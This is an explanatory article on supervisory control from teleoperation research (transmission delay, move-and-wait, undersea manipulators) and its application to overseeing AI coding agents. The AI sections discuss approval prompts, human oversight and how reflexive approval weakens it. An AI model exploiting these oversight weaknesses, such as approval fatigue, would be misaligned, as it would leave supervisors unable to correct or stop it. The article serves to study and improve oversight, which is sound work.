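# Supervisory control from teleoperation and its use in overseeing AI agents

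## What supervisory control is and what overseeing an AI agent involves

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person, the supervisor, sets goals for a machine, instructs it, watches it and corrects it, while the machine carries out the work itself. For example, suppose an operator on a ship is using a robot arm to pick up a wrench from the sea floor. Under manual control, the operator moves a joystick and the arm copies each movement, while a camera shows how far the gripper still has to go. With supervisory control, the operator tells a computer on the arm to fetch the wrench, then watches as the computer works out the movements, senses contact and closes the gripper.

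The idea grew out of teleoperation, the control of a machine at a distance by a human operator. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much to shape the theory. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern remote arms to about 1945, when Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical linkages for handling radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly signal delay disturbs such work, and the Surveyor lunar landers showed the same on a real mission. Supervisory control followed as a way round the delay. It also helps where there is no delay, because an arm that is about to drop something needs a quicker reaction than a distant person can give. Nor does the machine have to be far away: Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, counts aircraft autopilots and factory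 automation as supervisory control too. (The "supervisory control theory" of discrete-event systems, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, is a different subject with the same name.)

### The supervisor's five functions

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict and a loose definition. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself senses the results of its actions and responds to them. In the loose sense, the computer only has to expand a command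 into detailed movements or condense raw data into a readable display, even if it never checks what its movements achieved.

The difference between the strict and loose senses of supervisory control matters when something changes. If the wrench rolls away, an arm under strict supervisory control detects that its gripper is empty and reaches again, while an arm that meets only the loose definition closes on the sand where the wrench used to be. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer, may not be able to tell which kind of machine it is.

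Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means setting the goal, the constraints and the strategy. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions the machine can carry out. Monitoring means watching the work and judging whether it is going as intended. Intervening means revising the instructions or taking over. Learning means using lessons from the finished job to improve the next plan.

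The scheme also applies to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with such agents. One developer brought the task of moving a blog to PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Such a task might run as follows, alongside the wrench example.

| Function | Fetching a wrench with a remote arm | Moving a blog to a new database with a coding agent |
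|---|---|---|
| Plan | Choose the wrench, the side to approach from and the greatest force the gripper may use | Decide that the old database stays untouched until every post has been copied |
| Teach | Mark the wrench on the screen, enter the force limit, send the command | Write the task and its limits in a message to the agent |
| Monitor | Watch the camera picture and the force reading | Follow the commands the agent runs and the test results that come back |
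| Intervene | Stop the arm when it starts to drag a cable | Interrupt when the agent starts to rewrite the blog's page designs |
| Learn | Note that an approach from above stirs up less mud | Add a standing instruction to try every migration on a copy first |

Two loops connect the functions. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching. For example, the supervisor stops the arm, tells it to keep clear of the cable and lets it carry on. This loop may repeat many times within one job. The outer loop runs from learning back to planning, usually only after a job is over. Older accounts use slightly different labels. Sheridan and Hennessy write "instructing" for teaching, reserve "inner" for the small adjustments a supervisor makes while monitoring, and call the loop from intervening to instructing the intermediate one.

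People do worst at monitoring and intervening. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call monitoring the hardest function to sustain, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. How closely people monitor also depends on how much they trust the machine, and Sheridan and Hennessy stress that perceived trustworthiness drives people's behaviour, whether or not the machine deserves that trust. A supervisor who trusts the machine too little spends time checking low-level functions, and past some point would do better to take the job back. Supervisors can also trust the machine too much. The workshop report cites a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer program despite evidence in front of them that they did it better and faster themselves.

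Intervening is difficult because the supervisor has to understand the situation before acting on it. Murphy gives the example of the crash of DarkStar, an American drone. The satellite link added a seven-second lag, the display was better suited to engineers diagnosing a fault afterwards than to a pilot in flight, and the pilot needed time to switch from watching to flying. Murphy judges that even experts could not have taken over in time. A stop button or a manual mode is therefore weak protection unless somebody has also designed the handover of control.

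### Feedback and transmission delay

Feedback is information about the result of an action that arrives in time to shape the next one. A person who reaches for a cup with their eyes open works in a closed loop, because they can see their hand and correct its path. An open-loop move is a movement or series of actions made without feedback on its result until it ends. Reaching for the cup with eyes shut is open-loop, because the hand goes where the person first aimed it.

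Supervisory control puts one feedback loop inside another. In the inner loop, the arm that fetches the wrench uses its force sensors to correct its movement many times a second. The outer loop runs through the supervisor, and it may stay open for the whole fetch, leaving the supervisor without feedback, if no picture arrives until the end. The arm's sensors can detect that it is holding a wrench, but the supervisor only finds out later whether it is the right one.

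Transmission delay, the time the communication link adds between sending a command and seeing its effect, first forced engineers to separate the two loops. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) explains why a delay can make a loop unstable as well as slow. A controller works by pushing against an error. If the error swings back and forth *f* times a second and each correction comes *T* seconds late, the correction lags the error by *f* × *T* of a cycle. Once the lag reaches half a cycle, at *f* = 1/(2*T*), the error has changed sign by the time the push arrives, so the push adds to the swing it should have damped. If the controller responds strongly at that frequency (with a gain above one), the swings grow. For a delay of three seconds, the critical frequency is one swing every six seconds, before counting any sluggishness in the arm itself. An operator can avoid this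 instability by correcting gently and slowly, or by stopping after every move until its result is visible, a strategy known as move-and-wait.

The delay depends on where the machine is. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, according to ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017), so the round trip takes about 2.6 seconds. Equipment along the way adds more delay. *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars* (Trimble, 2017) puts the total for a lunar machine at six to more than forty seconds, depending on data rates and communications overhead.

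A signal takes four to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, or eight to 48 minutes for a round trip, according to NASA's *Space Communications*. The one-way figures look slightly rounded up, since light would take about three to 22 minutes to cover the distances NASA quotes. Trimble gives 14 to 40 minutes for the round trip.

Radio hardly carries under water, so an untethered vehicle has to communicate by sound. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank estimates that a signal takes one second each way at a distance of about 5,000 feet. The acoustic link also carries little data. At the 10,000 bits a second that Verplank assumes, even a coarse television picture takes eight seconds to send, so at least ten seconds pass between the camera taking a picture and the vehicle receiving the operator's response.

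A delay of a few seconds changes how people operate a rover. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2018) describes a simulated geological survey with a rover, in which a video delay of 2.6 seconds raised exploration time by 150% compared with a delay of at most 0.4 seconds. In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025) had operators drive a simulated lunar rover with delays of zero, four, six and eight seconds. With a delay, the operators drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a heavier workload. They all still got through every type of terrain, which seems to conflict with Trimble's view that joystick driving from Earth is impossible even at lunar distance. However, the simulation was easier than driving on the Moon would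 be. The operators who faced the longest delays also had a display aid and about three hours of training for each delay, while the earlier group had half an hour of training, so comparisons between the shorter and longer delays are unreliable.

Penin and Matsumoto report that supervisory control is the most widely accepted method for teleoperation with delays of several minutes, such as those between Earth and Mars. They describe the control loop as running at the remote site, with the operator only occasionally changing objectives and solving problems.

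### AI agents, tool calls and approval prompts

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking many actions through software tools. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the user's task and a list of tools, such as one that runs a command and one that edits a file. The model writes a request specifying a tool and how to use it. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until its output indicates that the task is finished. Each action taken this way is a tool call. Park and colleagues note that a developer can give such an agent a high-level direction and leave it to plan its approach, explore the existing code, run commands and change several files.

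An agent that runs the blog's tests, finds three failures, edits the code and runs the tests again is under supervisory control in the strict sense defined in 1984, because it closes a loop through its environment. It can do so many times before the developer looks, which is more than some older machines called "supervised" did.

An approval prompt puts the person back into that loop by holding a tool call until the user answers. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a tiered system for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, in which the need for approval depends on the type of tool. Users can also write rules that allow certain calls without a prompt. Anthropic explains that if the user answers No and gives a reason, the model receives the reason and the agent continues, while a No without a comment in the main conversation stops the agent's turn. A refusal with a reason therefore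 combines intervening and teaching, two steps in Sheridan's inner loop.

In this area, regulators and researchers mostly use the broad term "human oversight." Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose calling a measure "control" if it acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, and reserving "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. By these definitions, an approval prompt would be control, and reading the agent's log the next morning would be oversight. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person who only approves predetermined decisions can supply "a veneer of human oversight" over an automatic process. An approval prompt fits that description if the user lacks the time or knowledge to say no.

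### A slow signal and a fast machine

A teleoperator has to wait because the signal is slow. The supervisor of an AI agent rarely has this problem, but the agent acts faster than the supervisor can read. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. At forty an hour, a person who checked every message would have ninety seconds for each and no time for anything else, so the agent would save them little or no time over writing the replies themselves.

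A rover on Mars and an AI agent both have to do some work without human feedback. The rover must work without it for at least as long as a signal takes to travel to Earth and back. An agent's supervisor can choose the length of each approval step, which is the stretch of work that one human approval covers. A step can be as short as a single tool call, but shorter steps take more of the supervisor's time and attention.

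There are reasons to keep the step short. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervision has to happen while the agent runs, because reviewing finished output misses many errors and advance testing cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do. Some actions also cannot be undone, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rolling back or switching off may not help in those cases.

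Baum and colleagues argue instead that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating. They would put most of the effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, and set conditions in advance for when the agent must stop and ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes how repeated approval requests make people less careful until they approve by reflex. If that is right, a person who approves two hundred tool calls in an afternoon may give less protection than one who reads five plans carefully. How often this happens, and at what step size, are empirical questions.

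Operators of remote arms and rovers worked for decades on the questions that an AI agent's supervisor now faces: how large a step the machine should take between checks, how to see what it is about to do, and how long it can safely go on alone. Their experience is useful but needs to be applied with some care. Baum and colleagues observe that Sheridan's framework grew up around physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as whether a gripper is holding a wrench. A program can pass all its tests and still do something its owner never wanted. Park and colleagues add that the older machines mostly carried out goals or instructions that people had specified, while a coding agent decides more about how to do the job, so they rework the five functions into seven stages.

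## Move-and-wait control in the MIT manipulator experiments

In the early 1960s, engineers did not know whether a person could control a remote arm if the picture of it arrived seconds late. McCandlish (1966) recalls in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that some had thought it impossible. William Ferrell, a doctoral student of Sheridan's at MIT, showed that people could do it, although the work took longer as the delay grew.

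In the first published experiment, described in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), operators grasped a small block with a very simple gripper that could move in two directions, open and close. They could see the gripper clearly but not the control mechanism on their own side, and they worked with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) compared simple tasks with complex ones. Without instruction, most operators adopted move-and-wait, stopping after each move to see its result. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a delayed task would take from measurements made without delay.

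### Why continuous control overshoots

Suppose a gripper is 30 centimetres to the left of a block, the operator moves it at 10 centimetres a second, and the picture arrives three seconds late. After three seconds the gripper has reached the block, but the screen still shows it at its starting point, so the operator keeps going. After six seconds the screen shows the gripper at the block, but the real gripper is 30 centimetres past it. The operator reverses at once. For another three seconds the screen shows the gripper moving further right, though it is already on its way back. At twelve seconds the screen shows it back at the block, while the real gripper is back where it started, and the cycle repeats.

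Each correction was reasonable for the error shown on the screen, but the picture was three seconds old, and movements already under way had changed the actual error by the time the operator responded. If the operator also moves faster when the error looks larger, the swings can grow.

Moving gently prevents this but is surprisingly slow. In the simplest model of continuous control, the operator sets the gripper's speed in proportion to the gap visible on the screen. Let *k* be the fraction of that gap the operator closes per second and *T* the delay in seconds. The gripper settles on the target without overshooting only if *k* × *T* is no more than 1/*e*, or about 0.37. If *k* × *T* exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, the swings grow without limit. With a three-second delay, the operator can therefore close at most 12% of the visible gap per second without overshooting, and loses control above 52%.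 At the 12% rate, reducing an error of 100 units to 1 takes about 19 seconds. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes the same limit as a cap on the closed-loop bandwidth, which is roughly how fast a change the person and the arm together can follow.

Stopping after each move is another way to keep the gripper from swinging. Once the gripper has stood still for a full delay, the picture shows its present position, so the next correction starts from the true error. As long as each move reduces the error, the errors keep shrinking, however long the delay is. Increasing the delay from three seconds to thirty only makes the waits ten times as long.

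Even a short delay can spoil continuous control. Penin and Matsumoto report that in experiments by Ferrell and co-workers, a delay of 0.3 seconds was enough to break operators' hand-eye coordination. Recent measurements are similar. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay, and the first significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The drivers deliberately slowed down to keep the robot under control. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes remote operators overshooting, waiting for feedback and reversing, and finds little benefit in cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds.

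In surgery, even shorter delays cause problems. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) cites experiments in which overshoot and oscillation appeared at delays as short as 50 milliseconds, and gives 300 milliseconds as the point where surgeons began to consider an operation unsafe. As a remedy, it tests changing the scale between the surgeon's hand movements and those of the instrument. This reduced errors but lengthened the task, the same tradeoff an operator makes by choosing a smaller *k*.

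### Predicting how long a delayed task takes

Under move-and-wait, the time a task takes divides into time spent working and time spent waiting. Sheridan and Ferrell's formula adds the two:

t(I) = t_0(I) + N(I) × (t_r + t_d)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- I is the index of difficulty, which depends on how far the gripper has to travel and how precisely it has to stop.
- t(I) is the time the task takes with the delay.
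- t_0(I) is the time the same task takes without it.
- N(I) is the number of times the operator waits for feedback.
- t_r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds.
- t_d is the transmission delay.

For example, a task that takes four seconds without delay and needs three waits would take 4 + 3 × (2.1 + 0.2) = 10.9 seconds with a delay of 2.1 seconds. Each further second of delay would add three seconds. N equals the number of moves if the operator has to wait to see that the last move succeeded, and is one less otherwise.

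Only t_d on the right-hand side relates to the delay, and an engineer can measure it from the communication link without an operator. For the other terms, the experimenter times people doing the task with live feedback and determines how many open-loop moves they need. The prediction assumes that a delay lengthens each pause but doesn't change the number of moves. This is plausible because the moves are open-loop either way. If a person finishes a short reach before they have time to correct it by eye, the reach will be the same whether the picture is live or three seconds old.

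Ferrell modified the 1963 method and found that it then predicted completion times accurately. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (2019) also found a straight-line relationship with delay, both for controls that set a robot's position and for controls that set its speed. The relationship held whether the delay came before or after the control action.

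McCandlish also tested a speed control, on an early computer with a screen. Three friends spent several hundred hours steering a pair of simulated fingers that had to pick up a block and put it into a hole. Like Ferrell, McCandlish found that delay does not make the work impossible. Performance also did not seem to suffer when the operators had only intermittent pictures, or pictures with no indication of speed. Move-and-wait would explain this, because an operator who looks only after everything has stopped can manage with a still image. McCandlish concluded that a low-capacity link might be enough, or that several operators might take turns on one video channel.

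According to the formula, an operator can save time by waiting less often or by shortening each wait. More accurate moves reduce the number of waits, as does letting a computer on the arm handle more of the task between checks. A predictive display shortens each wait by showing the expected result before the real one arrives. For an AI agent that stops at approval prompts, the wait is mostly the time a person takes to notice the prompt, read it and answer.

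### How many moves a task needs

The number of waits depends on how many moves the operator needs to get within tolerance of the target. Ferrell found that a simple statistical model correctly predicted the number of moves for positioning in one dimension from the task's difficulty. Models of this kind are based on the fact that when people move without feedback, their errors scatter around the target, and a long move usually misses by more than a short one. After each move, the operator looks at the remaining distance and makes a shorter move, continuing until the gripper is within tolerance.

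Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gripper has to travel 100 units and stop within 1 unit of the target, and that every move leaves an error that is a fixed fraction of the move's length. With an error of 10%, the first move leaves 10 units to go and the second leaves 1, so two moves are enough. With an error of 30%, the remaining distance falls from 100 to 30, 9, 2.7 and 0.81, which takes four moves. If the delay is three seconds, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the operator looks after every move, the operator waits a total of 6.4 seconds in the first case and 12.8 seconds in the second. The table adds a looser and a tighter tolerance.

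| Permitted error after travelling 100 units | Moves at 10% error | Waiting time | Moves at 30% error | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1 | 3.2 s | 2 | 6.4 s |
| 1 unit | 2 | 6.4 s | 4 | 12.8 s |
| 0.1 units | 3 | 9.6 s | 6 | 19.2 s |

This excludes the time spent moving. Even so, move-and-wait compares well with the gentle continuous approach described above, which takes about 19 seconds to get within 1 unit and another three before the operator can see that it has.

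Making the tolerance ten times tighter adds one move if each move leaves an error of 10% of its length, and about two if it leaves 30%, no matter how tight the tolerance was to begin with. In general, if *D* is the distance, *w* the tolerance and *r* the fraction of each move left over as error, the number of moves is log(*D*/*w*) divided by log(1/*r*), rounded up. The number therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so an operator who aims well needs fairly few extra moves to be more precise. Many more are needed as *r* approaches 1, because each move then removes only a small part of the error.

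Real errors vary from move to move, so the model has to be statistical. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the move's length. About 8% of first moves would then land within 1 unit of the target. An operator whose first move ended 10 units away would miss again on the second about a third of the time. Two equally skilled people can therefore need different numbers of moves for the same job, and an extra move is very noticeable when the delay is long.

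Psychologists already knew of a logarithmic rule for ordinary hand movements. *Master-Slave Manipulator Performance for Various Dynamic Characteristics and Positioning Task Parameters* (Book and Hannema, 1980) describes how Paul Fitts measured the difficulty of moving between two targets as log₂(2*A*/*B*), where *A* is the distance between them and *B* is the width of the band in which the hand may land. Movement time increased linearly with this index, with a correlation above 97% across 16 combinations of distance and width. One simple explanation is that the person makes decisions at equal intervals, each halving the remaining distance. When feedback is delayed, an observer can see a similar series of corrections because the operator has to stop between them.

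### Six degrees of freedom and a 3.5-second delay

Ferrell's gripper could do little more than slide and grasp, so it was unclear whether the results would hold for an arm that could also lift, tilt and turn an object. Black (1970) tested this in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, an MIT thesis that Sheridan supervised and NASA supported. The experiments used an arm with six degrees of freedom that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand.

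Black produced the delay by running one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second played it back 3.5 seconds later, after the tape had travelled the 26.25 inches between them at 7.5 inches a second. Drapes hid the arm from the operator, and white noise in a headset covered the whine of the motors and the sound of falling objects, so the delayed picture was the operator's only source of information.

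Three students, none of whom had used a remote arm before, each practised for four and a half hours. They then did three tasks: stacking one block on another, moving a peg from one hole to another, and lowering a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. In the easy peg task, for example, a half-inch peg went into a one-inch hole, and in the hard one the hole was an eighth of an inch wider than the peg. Each student did ten trials of every combination of task, version and delay condition, for a total of 360 trials. Black paid the students a flat fee per session, so that working faster raised their hourly pay.

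All three students used move-and-wait, as did everyone in the preliminary tests. Black had not suggested it to them, and they did not know of the earlier studies. At first they moved too far in every direction, but this improved with practice. They found it natural to move the arm in several directions at once and then wait, rather than align it in one direction at a time.

The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black calls the factor of ten a coincidence, because a different delay would have given a different ratio. Black also timed three parts of each task: getting hold of the object, transporting it and positioning it. With the delay, positioning took up a larger share of the total time and transport a smaller one, while the share for getting hold of the object hardly changed. An operator can carry a block most of the way in one large move, but aligning it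 takes many small moves, with a wait after each.

In the plate task, hole size made no clear difference to positioning time without the delay, but the smaller hole was significantly harder with it. In the peg task, hole size had a very clear effect without the delay and a statistically weak one with it, because the students differed in how they responded to the harder version. Black suspects that these differences arose from the flat television picture, on which the students often misjudged whether the peg was above the hole or in front of it. The division of time was consistent across all three tasks, so it is stronger evidence that precise work suffers most than the comparison of hole sizes is.

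The average completion time rose linearly with the average number of waits, as Ferrell had found with the simpler machine. Black used only one length of delay, so the study confirms the role of N in the formula but could not test the role of t_d. The times also describe only successful attempts, because when a student made an error that changed the task, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later.

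Some of Black's observations cast doubt on the assumption that a delay does not change the number of moves. With a live picture, the students learned to judge depth by moving the object quickly back and forth around its final position. They could not do this with a delay of 3.5 seconds. They also became more careful when they expected a difficult alignment, and sometimes stopped to look while still carrying the object. In the peg task, one such stop in every second trial would account for the extra 1.9 seconds of transport time in the hard version. A prediction based on live performance would leave out these extra waits, and it seems most likely to underestimate the time needed where the view is poor or a mistake would have serious consequences.

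Waiting was also physically difficult. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and breathing alone could move it far enough to spoil a fine alignment. Black recommended a brake that would lock the arm while the operator waited. Without one, the gripper may move before its picture arrives, so the operator is again correcting an old error.

### Delayed force feedback

The students in Black's experiment also had trouble because they could not feel what the arm was touching. They sometimes pressed its jaws into the table so hard that it could move only upwards, and they could go through several rounds of moving and waiting before they noticed. The arm could send contact forces back to the operator's hand, but Black had switched this function off. Ferrell had shown in 1966 that feeding forces back after a delay makes such a system unstable.

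Delayed forces cause more trouble than delayed pictures because they move the operator's hand. Suppose the arm touches a wall while the operator is still pushing forward. The force reaches the operator late and pushes the hand back. The control transmits this movement as a new command, so the arm backs away from the wall without the operator intending it. The force on the hand then disappears, again after a delay. Because the hand was pushing against that force, it springs forward and drives the arm into the wall again. Move-and-wait offers much less protection here because an operator can ignore an old picture until it is up to date, but cannot ignore a push in the same way.

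Engineers have since found ways to keep these systems stable. Penin and Matsumoto describe one, which is to design the link so that it cannot add energy to the movement, but they class such methods as solutions for short delays, not for delays of several seconds. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* reports that stabilising methods also lengthen the task, so surgeons may often do better without force feedback. Black suggested showing the contact force on a screen. The operator would still see it late, but could wait for the reading to settle, as with any other picture.

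### Preventing operators from pausing

If pausing protects accuracy, operators who have no time to pause should make larger errors. Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study meant to inform telesurgery, in which a surgeon operates on a patient through a remote robot. Twelve men steered the tip of a general-purpose robot arm through eight small gates arranged in a square. The video system already had a delay of a quarter to half a second, and the researchers added up to 2.5 seconds more.

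In the trials without a time limit, the error did not keep rising with the delay. From about 1.5 seconds of added delay, the participants began to pause between movements to wait for the delayed picture, which made their completion times longer. The pauses hid the effect that the researchers wanted to measure, so they set a 90-second limit for the course and used a beep and an on-screen signal to show when the robot should pass each gate.

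With this pacing, errors were larger than in the untimed trials and kept growing at delays beyond 1.5 seconds. Some participants could not finish in time. Novices sometimes went back to moving and pausing despite the signals, which kept them on the path but put them over the time limit. Korte and colleagues conclude that there is a threshold at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. The statistical support is limited, because the paced trials showed significant differences only among participants with experience of remote control or three-dimensional video games, not in the group as a whole. The threshold is also much higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 seconds at which other studies found the first losses in performance, and it would be higher still if it included the video system's own delay. However, the two kinds of study measured different things, since performance can get worse well before people change their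 strategy.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact number. A deadline took away the pauses that had kept the participants' errors down, without making them better at working with a delay. Korte and colleagues propose that on missions beyond low Earth orbit, where the delay would be too long for direct surgery, a robot carry out short segments of an operation by itself, with the surgeon deciding between segments whether and how to continue.

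## Commands instead of movements in undersea manipulators

An operator waits less often if a remote arm can do more between instructions. From the mid-1960s, the MIT group tried to achieve this by putting a computer at the remote end, so that the operator could send goals, such as picking up a block, instead of movements.

### A simulated arm with three routines

The simulation McCandlish used to study delay in 1966 was also an early test of this idea. The operator steered the simulated fingers to the block and the hole with two knobs, and could also use three switches that each started a short program for a part of the job that needed precision.

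The first program used touch sensors to close the fingers on the block, then lifted it. The second found the hole by feel. It lowered the block to the ground, recorded the height, lifted the block, moved it to the right and lowered it again, repeating this until the block came to rest lower than before. The third program set the block down and let go. The operator could switch off any program, but still had to steer the fingers to the block, carry it close to the hole and choose when to start each program.

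Two men fitted the block into a hole only 0.07 inches wider than the block, with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds. To measure how much attention the task took, McCandlish counted each change of a knob or switch as a command. The table gives the averages.

| Operator and delay | Commands by hand | Commands with all three programs | Time by hand | Time with all three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
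| First operator, no delay | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90 s | 140 s |
| Second operator, no delay | 22.0 | 17.1 | 91 s | 129 s |
| First operator, 12.8 s | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210 s | 207 s |
| Second operator, 12.8 s | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230 s | 286 s |

With the long delay, the programs cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators, but one saved almost no time and the other took nearly a minute longer. The first operator was 53 seconds faster with the programs than in an earlier attempt by hand with the delay, which took 260 seconds. But he later did almost as well without them, so practice probably explains most of the gain.

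McCandlish had expected the programs to save time by removing waits. However, the operators still waited to see whether each program had worked, and the programs were slow, as the trials without delay show. The operators also tended to want a picture while a program ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended.

The benefit was reduced effort, as both men found the delayed task much easier with the programs and one objected to doing it without them. But they had to learn to use the programs, and the early trials showed little advantage. At first the men thought they only had to press switches, when they still had to judge distances and times.

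*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) traces the general proposal for supervisory control to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on machines in deep space. Sheridan and Ferrell presented a paper on the subject, *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (1969), at an international conference on artificial intelligence.

A larger set of commands would let the operator ask for more, but McCandlish thought it would also make the operator work harder to put an intention into terms the machine can use.

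### Working through water

In 1966 a hydrogen bomb lay on an undersea slope off Palomares, Spain, with its parachute attached. The crewed submersible Alvin got tangled while attaching a marker, so an unmanned vehicle, CURV I, made the attachments and raised the bomb. Within a decade more than 50 remote vehicles were in use. They kept people out of danger, but Brooks and Sheridan report that divers worked about four times as fast as remote arms or crewed submersibles with arms.

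A cable to the surface is heavy and drags through the water, but an acoustic link has only a hundredth of the capacity of an optical cable, according to Brooks and Sheridan. Commands suit an acoustic link because a command to remove a nut needs far less capacity than video. Mud can also hide the work, and the link can fail altogether, so the vehicle should be able to carry on, stop or return to the surface by itself.

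Factory robots of the 1970s could repeat recorded movements, but only if each part was in the same place every time. Brooks and Sheridan call a task "absolute" if it meets this condition, as when an arm fetches a tool from a rack fixed to its own vehicle. Removing a nut from a wellhead is a "relative" task, because the actions are known in advance but the nut's position is not. Brooks and Sheridan expected that computer vision would not be able to find the nut reliably for many years. In their system, the operator finds the nut and places the hand on it, and the computer then removes it.

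### Teaching by demonstration and command

Thurston Brooks built the system, called SUPERMAN, as a master's student under Sheridan. It used a master-slave arm, in which a remote "slave" arm copies the movements of a "master" arm that the operator holds. The operator taught it by moving the slave into position and pressing buttons. For example, teaching it to remove a nut went roughly as follows:

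1. Declare the task relative, place the hand on the nut and press a button to record the position.
2. Enter a grip force.
3. Turn the hand by 180 degrees and record that position.
4. Tell the arm to pull back slightly and measure the resistance.
5. If the resistance is above a set limit, the nut is still on the bolt, so return, let go and repeat from the first position. Otherwise, stop.

The operator demonstrates the positions because they are hard to describe, and uses commands for the force limit and the repetition because those are hard to demonstrate. A second program could put the nut in a box, and the operator could combine the two programs and start them with one button.

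The same program works on a nut at a different angle because the computer stores each position relative to the first. Let *H*₀ be a matrix that gives the hand's position and orientation, relative to the vehicle, when it first touches the nut during teaching. Let *H*ₖ be the same for the *k*th recorded position. The computer works out

M_k = H_0⁻¹ × H_k

which describes how to get from the first position to the *k*th, as seen from the hand. When the operator later places the hand on another nut, at *G*₀, the computer sends it to

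G_k = G_0 × M_k

If the hand pulled back five centimetres along a horizontal bolt during teaching, it will pull up five centimetres along a bolt that points up.

The computer monitored the force on each joint. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away, sounded an alarm and stopped it until the operator chose whether to continue. The operator could also take over at any time by pulling on the master arm. By then the slave had moved but the master had not, so the slave would have jumped to the master's position if it had immediately started copying the master again. Brooks therefore had the computer keep the difference between the two arms' positions at takeover and then gradually reduce it to zero. The operator could speed this up with a button, since the computer could not determine how precise an emergency movement needed to be.

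### Manual and supervisory control compared

Brooks tested SUPERMAN on six tasks: fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, sorting 13 blocks into two buckets, turning a valve and digging. The manual alternatives were switches, a joystick, and a master-slave arm with or without force feedback. Operators had one or two camera views. There was no transmission delay and the picture was clear, so the conditions favoured manual control.

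The study took 680 runs. Trained operators had practised for an average of 20 hours, and untrained ones for three. Three people did each of the first four tasks, but only Brooks did the last two.

Supervisory control was faster than every manual method except the arm with force feedback for fetching and returning the tool and removing the nut. Both kinds of master-slave arm were faster than supervisory control for sorting and digging. On the valve task, supervisory control outperformed all four manual methods when the operator had one camera view, but only the more complicated manual controls when the operator had two. Brooks and Sheridan conclude that supervisory control improves performance for every form of manual control except the arm with force feedback, but this claim is too broad given the results for sorting and digging.

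Supervisory control generally led to fewer errors, such as collisions, but it introduced a new one. In the sorting task, operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm put the block in the wrong bucket. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* also reports that operators complained of fatigue and boredom under manual control and needed rests between runs, but did the supervisory runs back to back without such complaints. This was observed afterwards and not measured in the experiment.

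Brooks and Sheridan explain that the computer lost time on calculations and followed fairly rigid paths, while people adapted their movements as they went. In theory, a computer could copy the best human movement and be at least as fast. Untrained operators gained more from the computer than trained ones did. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system, also found shorter completion times under supervisory control and a preference for it over manual control.

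The SUPERMAN times leave out the time needed to teach the programs, which matters for a job that comes up only once. If, to use invented numbers, teaching took ten minutes and the program then saved 30 seconds per nut, the operator would break even at the twentieth nut. Sheridan and William Verplank had suggested that supervisory control, with programming time included, would be slower for simple tasks and faster for complex ones. Brooks's results neither confirmed nor refuted this, partly because the tasks had no independent measure of complexity.

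### Compensating for a moving target

SUPERMAN's nut program assumed that the nut stayed still relative to the vehicle while the arm worked, but a vehicle floating in a current may drift. If the hand is 10 centimetres from a valve and the vehicle drifts 4 centimetres away, the gap grows to 14 centimetres. The operator has to notice this on a delayed picture and correct it while the drift continues.

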